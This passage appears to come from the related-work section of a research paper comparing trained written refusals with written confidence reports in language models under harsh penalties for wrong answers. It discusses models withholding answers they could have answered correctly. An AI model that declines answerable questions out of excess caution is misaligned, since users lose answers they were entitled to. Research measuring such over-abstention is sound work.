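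RLEC trained on a mixture of mild and harsh targets, so it may not have faced the conditions that make models stop answering. Che and colleagues compared abstention with confidence reports under a harsh penalty, but their refusals were single tokens and their confidence reports came from a linear head. None of these studies trains written refusals and written confidence on the same questions at a penalty such as 4.5, then makes the models answer to measure which one withholds more answers it could have got right.
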